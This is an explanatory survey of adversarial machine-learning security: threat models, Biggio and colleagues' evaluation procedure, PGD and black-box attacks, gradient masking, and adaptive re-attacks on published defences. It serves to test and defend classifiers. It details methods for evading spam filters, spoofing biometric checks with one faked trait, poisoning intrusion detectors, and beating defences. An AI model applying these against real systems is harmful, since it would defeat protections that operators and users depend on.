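Evaluators keep the budget small mainly so they can be sure the correct answer hasn't changed. A picture of a cat with a tiny change is still a picture of a cat, so they can score thousands of altered images without asking anyone to look at them. Even so, the norm is not a good measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change by any of these norms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore treats the choice of norm and budget as part of the modelling assumptions.

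### The objection that real attackers make large changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that these assumptions match almost no real attacker. They found well over fifty recent papers on defences that all assumed the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only within a small norm budget. Many of these papers gave security as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what each may submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

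| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A given input with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
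| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching a pirated boxing match do not mind if the picture has an odd border. Spammers can design an image from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

Gilmer and colleagues also examined the examples in defence papers. The most common was a stop sign altered too subtly for a driver to notice, which a self-driving car then misreads. They pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

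They proposed a check called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unchanged inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary inputs make this attack easier. In the CIFAR-10 results of Robey and colleagues, the ordinary network misclassified 5.6% of unchanged images and the adversarially trained network misclassified 15.6%. An attacker who needed only one misclassified image would therefore need about 18 attempts on average against the ordinary network and about 6 against the adversarially trained one.

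Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He argued that the overall amount of error matters less for security than whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them against other models.

### Does failing the narrow test mean failing broader ones?

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, responded the following year. They agreed that passing a norm test does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but defended the tests by arguing that a model that fails one will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threat models too.

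The argument is sound whenever the realistic attacker can make every change that the narrow test allows, because the worst case over a larger set of changes is at least as bad as the worst case over any part of it. The person streaming the boxing match can alter every pixel, and tiny alterations keep the match watchable, so a copyright filter that fails the narrow test also fails against this attacker. The argument also assumes that the attacker in the test and the realistic attacker have the same goal, knowledge and starting inputs.

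For other attackers, the broader set does not contain the narrow one. A plain norm budget on keyword counts would let the attacker delete keywords from a PDF, which usually breaks the file, so a detector could fail the test only because of files that nobody can produce. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of cybersecurity classifiers, for tasks including malicious network traffic and phishing, in which attacks borrowed from fields such as image recognition produced similarly infeasible examples. An attacker who has to work through a camera faces a similar difficulty, because a tiny change to a road sign may stop working when the distance, angle or light changes.

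The assumed attacker may also know more about the model than a real one would. Most norm tests are white-box, meaning they give the attacker the whole model. But a social media site might ban an account the first time it uploads a prohibited picture, and Gilmer and colleagues think limited query access may be a reasonable assumption there. A model's failure on a white-box test does not show that an attacker with only a few attempts would succeed.

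The prediction may still often be right where it is not logically guaranteed. An attacker who cannot make some small changes may be able to make many larger ones, and the linear PDF detector failed even though the attacker could only add keywords. But outside digital images, "almost certainly" is a judgement about how systems tend to behave, and the evaluator has to check it by running the attack under the real constraints.

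Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a model can pass an evaluation and still fail against simple attacks that the evaluation excluded. They took the strongest known defence for handwritten digits, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, which nobody had broken within that limit. When they changed only the background of each image, by as much as they liked, and left the digit clearly readable, the network got every image wrong. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the network still answered correctly. This attack required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts. Raising the limit would not have helped, because a limit high enough to include these changes would also include images of other digits.

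A norm test is therefore better at rejecting a model than at approving one. It is also a doubtful way to rank defences, since Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best ones essentially optimised the test itself and did not seem to generalise to other threat models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes replacing norm budgets with changes generated by a model of how the data vary. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that even a broad set of changes covers only one type of attack, since training a classifier against altered inputs may not reveal a backdoor in its training data.

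The available evidence on real evasion mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector that examined images of web pages. Among 4,600 pages the detector marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image, and none appeared to have used an optimisation method. The sample leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, so it cannot rule out more sophisticated attacks. People who tried to defeat the face checks of ID.me, an identity service used by US state agencies, wore masks and wigs or held up pictures of someone else. An evaluator of either system would need to include such changes explicitly in the threat model, because a small pixel budget excludes nearly all of them.

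## The designer's workflow, applied to three classifiers

A threat model describes an attacker in words. To measure how a classifier performs against that attacker, a designer has to create the data the attacker would create and run the classifier on them. Biggio and colleagues set out a general procedure for this in their 2014 framework. They tried it on a spam filter, an identity check and a network intrusion detector, and each result contradicted a conclusion that ordinary testing or common belief would have supported.

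### Two filters with the same score

Two invented spam filters show how classifiers with equal scores can differ in security. Each filter sums the weights of the words in a message, adds a fixed number (the bias), and blocks the message if the total is zero or more. Both give the same spam message a score of 3.5.

Filter A gives the message a score of 3.5, from three suspicious words weighted 2, 1.5 and 1 and a bias of −1. It also has a good word, one typical of legitimate mail, which is weighted −1.5 and does not appear in the message. Filter B gives the same score, from ten suspicious words weighted 0.45 each and the same bias. None of filter B's good words lowers the score by more than 0.45.

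The spammer knows the weights. Misspelling a suspicious word so the filter no longer recognises it counts as one change, and so does adding a good word. The spammer's best plan is to start with the words that have the largest absolute weights.

| Words changed | Score on filter A | Score on filter B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 2.15 |
| 7 | −2.5 | 0.35 |
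| 8 | −2.5 | −0.1 |

The message gets past filter A after three changes and past filter B after eight. (Filter A's score stops falling after the fourth change because the spammer has run out of useful words.)

A single change can lower the score by no more than the largest weight, so bringing a score of s down to zero takes at least s divided by the largest weight. For filter A that is 3.5 / 2 = 1.75, so at least two changes, and for filter B it is 3.5 / 0.45 ≈ 7.8, so at least eight. A fair comparison needs a whole test set, because this is only one message and another might contain twenty of filter A's suspicious words.

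### The four steps

Biggio and colleagues' procedure has four steps, which the designer repeats for every attack worth considering:

1. Define the attack scenario. The designer states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and works out the best strategy for that attacker. The strategy specifies how the attack changes the proportions of the classes, what share of each class the attacker manipulates, and how the attacker alters the features.
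2. Model the data under attack, by turning the strategy into probabilities.
3. Build training and test sets that follow those probabilities.
4. Train the classifier on the one, test it on the other, and measure performance in the usual way.

Only the second and third steps need any new machinery. Let Y be the class of an example, either legitimate (L) or malicious (M), and let X be its features. Biggio and colleagues add a third variable, A, which is true (T) if the attacker has manipulated the example and false (F) otherwise. Each class is then a mixture of manipulated and untouched examples:

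p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = T) × p(A = T | Y) + p(X | Y, A = F) × p(A = F | Y)

The term p(A = T | Y) is the share of the class that the attacker manipulates. The designer assumes, as usual, that untouched examples follow the same distribution as the collected data. The distribution of manipulated examples usually has no formula, so the designer simulates the attack on real examples and treats the resulting collection as the distribution.

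Suppose 400 of 1,000 incoming messages are spam, and 100 of those come from senders who adapt to the filter. If the filter catches 95% of the 300 ordinary spam messages and 20% of the 100 adapted ones, it catches 285 + 20 = 305 of the 400, or about 76%. If every spammer adapts, it catches only 20%. Designers rarely know how many senders will adapt. Biggio and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which every attacker adapts, in both of their cases with attacks on test data.

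To build a set of n examples, the designer repeats the following n times:

1. Draw a class y from p(Y).
2. Draw a, manipulated or untouched, from p(A | Y = y).
3. Draw an example x of that class and status. If there is no formula for p(X | Y = y, A = a), pick one at random from a stored collection of such examples, and put it back afterwards.
4. Add x to the set with its label y.

The designer does this separately for the training set and the test set, because many attacks affect only one of them and leave the other unchanged. With cross-validation, the designer applies the attack to each pair of training and test sets and averages the results.

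The procedure needs care in two situations. If the simulated attack turns each malicious example into one doctored example, a collection of 200 malicious files yields only 200 distinct doctored examples, however many samples the designer draws. In some poisoning attacks, the attacker tailors each new example to the current training data, including the poison already added, so the examples are not independent draws and the designer has to add them one at a time.

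Biggio and colleagues expect the sampling error to be about as small as in ordinary cross-validation. This expectation does not cover the error from simulating an attack weaker than the best available.

The three cases put different values into the same model:

| | Spam filter | Identity check | Intrusion detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data that the attacker changes | Test | Test | Training |
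| What the attacker knows | The word weights and the threshold | The victim's identity and which traits the system checks | The features and the general type of classifier |
| Malicious examples manipulated | All | All | All that the attacker injects |
| What the designer varies | Number of words changed per message | Which trait the attacker fakes | Attacker's share of the training data |

### Eight spam filters

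In the spam case, the designer chooses between two kinds of linear classifier, a support vector machine and logistic regression, and decides whether the filter should look at 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words, which makes eight candidate filters. Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 emails, in order of arrival, from the public TREC 2007 collection. They trained the filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the next 10,000.

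Lowering a filter's threshold catches more spam but blocks more legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues therefore plotted the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked, and measured the area under this curve up to the point where the filter blocks 10% of legitimate mail. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and a filter that catches no spam at any threshold in that range scores 0.

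The simulated spammer could add or misspell any words in each message, up to a limit. As with the two invented filters, the best attack on a linear filter is easy to calculate. It goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, adding each good word that is missing and misspelling each bad word that is present, until it reaches the limit. Biggio and colleagues ran this attack on each of the eight filters, using that filter's own weights. Because the calculation is exact, the results are the true worst case for those messages and that limit.

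Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well, so a designer with only the ordinary test results could have picked any of them. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every limit, and a designer could choose it without losing accuracy on clean mail.

None of the eight filters was secure against a determined spammer. Each scored zero once the spammer could change enough words, between 30 and 50 depending on the filter. The designer can use the comparison to choose a filter, but whether even the best one is good enough depends on whether spammers are willing to change that many words.

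More evenly spread weights, as in filter B, would produce this kind of advantage, though the experiment does not establish that they caused it. Biggio and Roli describe several countermeasures from before 2010 that trained linear filters to use more uniform weights, so that a spammer would have to change more words. Xu and colleagues later gave these rules of thumb a theoretical basis by showing that training a linear support vector machine against worst-case changes is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. The right penalty depends on the attacker's budget. If the budget limits the total amount of change, the penalty falls on the largest weight, which determined how many changes filters A and B could withstand. Biggio and Roli report that filters trained this way clearly outperformed the earlier rules of thumb.

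### A fake face or a fake fingerprint

Some identity checks require two traits, such as a face and a fingerprint. Many people assume these checks are harder to cheat because an impostor would have to fake both traits. Biggio and colleagues tested that assumption on a common design, building on earlier experiments by other researchers.

One component compares the visitor's fingerprint with the stored fingerprint of the person the visitor claims to be, and another does the same for the face. Each gives a similarity score. The system then asks how much more likely those scores are for a genuine user than for an impostor. If the two scores are independent within each group, as Biggio and colleagues assumed, the rule is to accept the visitor when

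[p(finger | genuine) / p(finger | impostor)] × [p(face | genuine) / p(face | impostor)] ≥ t

where t is a threshold that the designer sets.

Multiplying the ratios makes the system vulnerable, because a very convincing match on one trait can outweigh a poor match on the other, just as a single heavily weighted word can determine filter A's output. Suppose t is 10 and an impostor's own face has a ratio of 0.02, which is strong evidence against the claim. If a copied fingerprint has a ratio of 10,000, the product is 200 and the system accepts the impostor.

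The data were scores published by NIST for 517 people. Comparing each person with their own record gave 517 genuine pairs of scores, and comparing each person with everyone else gave 266,772 impostor pairs. Biggio and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. To simulate a fake fingerprint, they replaced an impostor's fingerprint score with that of the genuine user under attack and left the face score alone. They did the reverse for a fake face. The simulated attacks used no search and no knowledge of the rule that combines the scores.

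For a fairly secure site, a designer might choose a threshold at which the system accepts 90% of genuine users and wrongly accepts 0.1% of impostors. The share of impostors accepted rose to 10% with a perfect fake face and to about 70% with a perfect fake fingerprint. The attack does not affect genuine users, so the system still accepted 90% of them.

These figures assume that the fake scores exactly as well as the real trait. Biggio and colleagues made this assumption because making hundreds of fake fingers and faces is laborious, and they concede that it may be too pessimistic. The figures also rest on the scores of only about 100 genuine users in the test set, so 0.70 is a rough estimate. The true figure is probably lower for a typical impostor with a home-made mould. Still, the result refutes the belief that an impostor must always fake both traits. A designer who has scores from actual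 fakes can add them to the attack examples and rerun the test without changing anything else.

### Poisoning an intrusion detector

The third system learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Its owner periodically retrains it on recent traffic, assuming that traffic is normal. An attacker can send carefully chosen packets while the owner is collecting this traffic, so that the retrained detector treats a real intrusion as normal.

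The detector represents each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in it, ignoring their order. An attacker can therefore take a packet from a planned intrusion and shuffle its bytes. The shuffled packet has the same features as the original but does no harm, so it is less likely to attract attention during collection. Biggio and colleagues copied the features of the test intrusions into the training data without building any packets.

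The designer's decision concerns a setting called γ (gamma), which controls how similar two packets have to be for the detector to treat them as alike:

similarity = exp(−γ × distance²)

At a distance of 3, the similarity is about 0.91 when γ is 0.01 and about 0.01 when γ is 0.5. Each training packet therefore influences the detector's output over a wide area when γ is small, but only for its close neighbours when γ is large.

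Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 normal packets from one day's traffic to a web server, then tested it on 20,000 normal packets from the next day and 205 malicious packets. They added poisoning samples until these made up half of the training data, and scored the detector with the same area measure they used for the spam filters.

On clean data, γ = 0.5 was slightly better, but it became worse than γ = 0.01 once poison made up only about 1% of the training data, or around 200 packets. With γ = 0.01, performance barely changed until the poison exceeded 30%, and then declined only slightly. Biggio and colleagues explain that a large γ makes the detector fit a separate peak around each training packet, including the poisoned ones, and the later intrusions fall inside those peaks. With a small γ, the surrounding 20,000 normal packets determine the detector's decision.

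They recommend γ = 0.01 unless the designer has good reason to think that no attacker could supply more than 1% of the training data. They compared only two values, chosen to make the contrast clear, so the case shows that such a reversal can happen but is little evidence of how common it is. The experiment also assumed that the poison exactly matched the later intrusions, which is less far-fetched than it sounds because the attacker chooses both.

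### Reading a security evaluation curve

The spam and intrusion results are security evaluation curves, which plot performance against attack strength. Strength may be the number of words changed, the size of the change to an image or the share of training data that is poisoned. As in the PDF malware study, each curve starts at the ordinary test result, where attack strength is zero, and a slower fall means a more robust model.

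Curves for two models may cross, as they did for the two values of γ. The better model then depends on how strong an attack the designer expects, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to choose between them. The designer needs to decide what range of strengths an attacker could plausibly reach and compare the curves only within that range. If a spammer would never change more than ten words because the message would stop making sense, it does not matter which filter is better when forty words are changed.

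The shape of a curve can also reveal that a defence works only against weak attacks, which a test at one small size of change would miss. Biggio and Roli give an example from their group's tests on the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 household objects. The group added a rule that made the classifier reject any image whose features were too far from those of the training images. The rule helped against small changes, though it caused some extra mistakes on unaltered images. It stopped helping when larger changes made the features of a doctored image indistinguishable from those of the object it was meant to imitate.

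The evaluator can draw a curve by running the attack at a series of budgets, each time letting the attacker use the whole budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Biggio and Roli prefer this to searching for the smallest change that causes a mistake. They argue that the curve supports a statement of the form "changes up to ε lower accuracy by at most δ", while the smallest changes give only an average.

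That criticism applies only to evaluators who report just the average, since recording the smallest change for every input gives the same curve. Biggio and Roli's other argument is stronger. They argue that inputs that fool one model by a wide margin are more likely to fool a different model too, so they better simulate an attacker who has to practise on a copy. With either method, the statement about ε and δ is certain only if the attack is the true worst case, as it was for the eight linear spam filters.

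### Using the results to choose a model

Biggio and colleagues use the procedure first to compare candidate models and then to evaluate the one the designer intends to deploy. Using different data for each step is sensible, because the best of eight candidates on one set of messages may have scored highest partly by luck, and a fresh set gives a fairer estimate of its performance.

Sometimes the more secure model is just as accurate, as with the spam filters. When it is not, the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up. For the intrusion detector, Biggio and colleagues considered a small loss of accuracy on clean data well worth the much greater resistance to poisoning.

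If none of the candidates is good enough, the designer can change another part of the system. Biggio and colleagues suggest filtering suspicious examples out of the training data, or choosing features that are harder to manipulate. A spam filter that matches words approximately will still recognise misspelled ones, and a fingerprint reader can check for signs that the finger is alive. In their chapter on support vector machines, they add that after the evaluation the designer must decide, knowing the risks, whether to deploy the classifier at all.

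### Limits of the procedure

According to Biggio and colleagues, one inherent limit of the method is that its results depend on the data, because the evaluation is an experiment on particular examples. A different collection of spam might put the eight filters in a different order, and 205 intrusions against one web server cannot represent every intrusion. The alternative is to derive the results mathematically from a complete model of the problem and the attacker, but they say this may be very difficult for real applications.

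The other limit is that a method meant for every application can give only general guidance on how to simulate an attack. Under the method, the designer specifies which features the attacker can change, for example, but recognizing that a word is easy to misspell takes knowledge of email. Most of the insight in the three cases came from this kind of knowledge, such as noticing that shuffling bytes leaves the detector's features unchanged.

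The perfect-fake assumption shows how much such details can matter. Without data on how well actual fakes score, the designer can calculate how well a perfect fake would do, but not how well most impostors would.

### Later versions and current software

The Cagliari group has restated the procedure several times. The version in the chapter on support vector machines, also from 2014, has six steps. The designer writes the attacker's aim as an explicit optimisation problem and, at the end, repeats the evaluation for attackers with more or less knowledge and capability. The group's tests on PDF malware followed that pattern.

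Biggio and Roli's survey reduces the attack strategy to one expression:

D\* = argmax of A(D′, θ) over all D′ in Φ(D)

D is the attacker's starting data, Φ(D) is the set of all permitted modifications, θ is what the attacker knows, and A (no longer the true-or-false variable from the mixture) measures how well the attack achieves its goal. The same expression covers evasion and poisoning, but poisoning takes far more computation because the designer has to retrain the classifier to see each modification's effect. In the 2014 intrusion case, Biggio and colleagues avoided this by copying the test intrusions, a choice based on intuition rather than optimisation. A more carefully designed poisoning attack might have done more damage to either setting.

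Software has made the later steps much easier. *AdversariaLib* (2016), described by its developers as the first open-source library for security evaluation, contained a single attack, the gradient-based one from the PDF study. Its successor, *secml* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2019), has built-in functions for drawing security evaluation curves. It covers evasion and poisoning and, unlike most rival libraries of the time, works on support vector machines and random forests as well as neural networks.

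The group's current library is SecML-Torch, for models built with PyTorch. An example in its documentation, about ten lines of code, runs a gradient attack with an L2 budget of 0.4 and calculates the accuracy on the altered inputs. This gives one point on the curve of accuracy against budget, and repeating the attack with other budgets gives the rest. The library can also combine several attacks and keep the worst result for each input. Version 1.4 includes two kinds of training-data attack, backdoors and flipped labels.

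A designer should check whether anyone still maintains a tool before relying on it. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 such projects on GitHub. On 21 January 2026, only five had any changes to their main code in the previous 180 days: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. The inactive projects included CleverHans, which had the most GitHub stars, and Foolbox, whose attacks SecML-Torch can use. An inactive tool may still work well, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out, but its developers may no longer be updating it for new versions of PyTorch or adding newly published attacks.

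They also found that evasion made up 89% of the attacks that the tools support. A designer repeating the spam experiment has plenty of code to choose from, but one worried about poisoned training data, as in the intrusion case, will probably have to write more of the simulation by hand.

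## Finding a strong attack and recognising a weak one

The best attack on a linear spam filter has an exact formula, but on a deep network the evaluator has to search for damaging inputs and may miss some. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups re-attacked published defences with better searches, and most of the reported robustness disappeared. They also produced checks that show when a search has gone wrong.

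### Projected gradient descent

The usual search on a neural network is projected gradient descent (PGD), best known from a 2017 paper by Mądry and others. Training a network also follows a gradient, but training changes the weights and keeps the image fixed. PGD keeps the weights fixed and changes the image:

1. Choose a loss that is large when the model is wrong.
2. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
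3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It shows, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would increase the loss.
4. Take a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
5. If the step leaves the budget, move back to the nearest allowed point. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, often a hundred times or more, and keep the most damaging image found along the way.
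7. Start again from other random points.

For a budget that limits the largest change to any one pixel, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give an update that amounts to

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj [ xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) ]

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, y is the correct label and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the step size α. Proj clips each pixel to its allowed range.

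Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.40, and the attack has a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.06. The first pixel may range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.30 to 0.50. The random start is (0.53, 0.36), and the loss rises when the first pixel gets darker and the second gets lighter.

| Step | Before | After the step | After projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.53, 0.36) | (0.47, 0.42) | (0.47, 0.42) |
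| 2 | (0.47, 0.42) | (0.41, 0.48) | (0.41, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.41, 0.48) | (0.35, 0.54) | (0.40, 0.50) |

If the model were linear, the signs of the gradient would be the same everywhere and one large step would reach the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, in 2014. Carlini and colleagues point out that it was meant to demonstrate how linear networks are, not to serve as a strong test. In a deep network the signs can change as the input changes, so the search has to keep recalculating them.

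The evaluator still has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the number of starts. For small photographs and a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of 1/255, though an attack in one earlier study needed a million. They also say that ten random starts work well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which sets the step size automatically. It begins with steps of twice the budget. Whenever progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. With the most common loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD settings on 32 of 43 networks.

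### Choosing the loss

The choice of loss can matter more than any of these settings. Most evaluators begin with cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. A network calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct class's score is far enough above the others, its probability rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0. The gradient is then zero, so it gives the search no direction in which to change the input.

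Tramèr and colleagues met this problem in a defence whose highest score was typically near 0 while the others were near −200. A score of −200 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The standard attack left the network with 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they divided all the scores by a constant, accuracy fell to 18%, which was suspicious because this division does not change any classification. The network classified each image by finding the nearest of ten fixed target points, so they had the attack minimise the distance to a wrong target instead of using cross-entropy. Accuracy fell below 0.5%.

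A common alternative is the margin loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Croce and Hein divide this margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores does not change the loss. If the correct class scores 8 and the wrong classes score 5 and 2, the margin is −3 and the ratio is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes the margin to −3,000 but leaves the ratio at −0.5. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 79.67% with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a version of the ratio loss.

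A targeted attack aims at particular wrong classes in turn. The search often does better this way, although an attacker who accepts any mistake has the easier task in theory. On networks that classify colour photographs, targeting the nine most likely wrong classes beat the untargeted attack in 35 of Croce and Hein's 36 comparisons.

### Attacks that do not use the model's gradient

Attackers who can only send queries cannot calculate a gradient. An evaluator with full access may have the same problem if the model includes a step such as JPEG compression, which rounds values and so has no useful gradient.

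| Attack | What it needs | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient (such as PGD) | The model's parameters | By default, in a white-box test |
| Score-based | Queries that return class scores | The gradient is missing or misleading, or the threat model allows only queries |
| Label-only | Queries that return the chosen class | The model hides its scores, or rounds them so coarsely that they no longer help |
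| Transfer | A similar model to practise on | The attacker cannot query the target, or as a check on the other attacks |

A score-based attack estimates the slope by trying small changes. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image separately, once up and once down, would take 6,144 queries per step. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used SPSA, which needs fewer queries per estimate. It moves every value up or down at random, all at once, then makes the opposite change and compares the two losses. The difference gives the slope along that random direction. SPSA averages many such estimates, takes a step and projects back into the budget as PGD does. Because it measures the loss over a short distance instead of at a single point, it can work on a surface that is jagged or flat at close range. It is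 orders of magnitude less efficient than using a true gradient where one exists.

Label-only attacks get less information from each query. The best-known one, the Boundary Attack, starts with an image the model already misclassifies. It moves towards the original image in random steps, rejecting any step after which the model classifies the image correctly. According to Carlini and colleagues, it often finds changes about as small as the best white-box attacks do, but needs many more queries. Black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries per image.

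A transfer attack develops damaging inputs on a substitute model and then uses them against the target. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF study, where the substitute was trained on the detector's outputs, this worked almost as well as attacking the real detector. Substitutes for deep networks often match their targets much less closely. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if training started from different random weights. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

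### Gradient masking

Suppose a designer rounds an ordinary network's class scores to three decimal places. Hardly any classifications change, so nearly all the damaging inputs are still there. But the loss is now flat almost everywhere, so PGD calculates a gradient of zero and stays at its random starting point. The evaluator has in effect tested the network on random noise. Robey and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 91% of noisy images correctly, but only 1.25% of attacked ones. With rounded scores and a single random start, it would appear to be about 91% robust.

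Gradient masking can make a model look more secure than it is by leaving the attack without a useful gradient. Similarly, the neural network in the PDF study appeared much more secure than its rivals because its score was nearly flat where the malicious files lay. A designer may mask gradients unintentionally, since many changes meant to remove perturbations also make the gradient useless.

Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true worst-case error and the error that the attack measures. Nobody can calculate the true worst-case error of a large network, but an evaluator can ask whether the attack would have found damaging inputs if they existed. An attack that follows gradients through a rounded output would not have found them, so the designer learns nothing about the model when that attack fails.

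### Two re-evaluations in 2018

By early 2018, many designers were testing defences with PGD or similar attacks and reporting high robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues chose several leading defences they suspected of obscurity and one they did not. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
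| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving the image towards typical training images (PixelDefend), CIFAR-10 | 75% | About 10% |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 36% | About 1% |
| A denoising network in front of the classifier, ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% | Just under 47% |

The denoising network had won a 2017 competition against more than a hundred attackers who could not see the model. Its designers' "white-box" test attacked the classifier without the denoiser, then passed the resulting inputs through both networks. This transfer test hardly lowered the accuracy. Uesato and colleagues instead treated the two networks as one and ran PGD on the whole.

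They also examined a detector that flags unlikely-looking images. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an attacker who ignored it. They then added a second term to the attack's loss to reward images that the detector scored as likely, and the detector caught none of the new examples.

This last attack is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used adaptive attacks against nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness or reliable detection against a fully informed attacker, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partially, within the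 limits each paper had set. They sorted the causes of masked gradients into three groups and developed a technique to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence includes a step that jumps between values. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. At ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so a small change between them has no effect on the code. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to calculate the output and a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. They called this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). At a budget of 0.031, the model kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA.

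Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices. The designers of the random resizing defence had attacked a small, fixed set of resizings and dismissed a larger attack as computationally "*impossible*". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random choices at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even when an image had to fool the model ten times out of ten to count as a successful attack.

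Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop of calculations before classifying, as PixelDefend does. The attacker can rewrite the input in terms of another variable that makes the loop unnecessary. Against PixelDefend, BPDA was enough to reduce accuracy to 9%.

The two defences without masked gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not bring the robustness of either below what its designers had claimed. Uesato and colleagues had found that, on the stronger defence, SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, which is some evidence that PGD missed few successful attacks on that defence.

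### Thirteen defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks

The obvious lesson was that designers should attack their own defences adaptively, and they soon did. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defence papers with adaptive attacks at almost none in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, before knowing which would fail, and defeated every one. In all but one case, the designers confirmed that the attacks worked. (The others did not reply to the first message.)

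Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, and usually targeted either the whole system at once or only the one component that mattered. A frequent mistake had been to reuse an attack that beat an earlier defence without asking how the new defence differed.

The defence in *The Odds are Odd* tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each input and checking whether the scores shifted unusually. This easily catches standard attacks. PGD makes the model extremely confident in the wrong answer, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop right at the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the classification. The paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Its adaptive attack averaged over the noise but still maximised the usual loss, so the resulting examples remained overconfident.

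Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal by picking an ordinary image of another class and altering the input until the network gave it the same scores as that image. The detector caught at most 17% of these inputs. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, although it still flagged some ordinary images by mistake. This shows that an attack can fail even with a good gradient if maximising its loss does not produce the input that the attacker wants.

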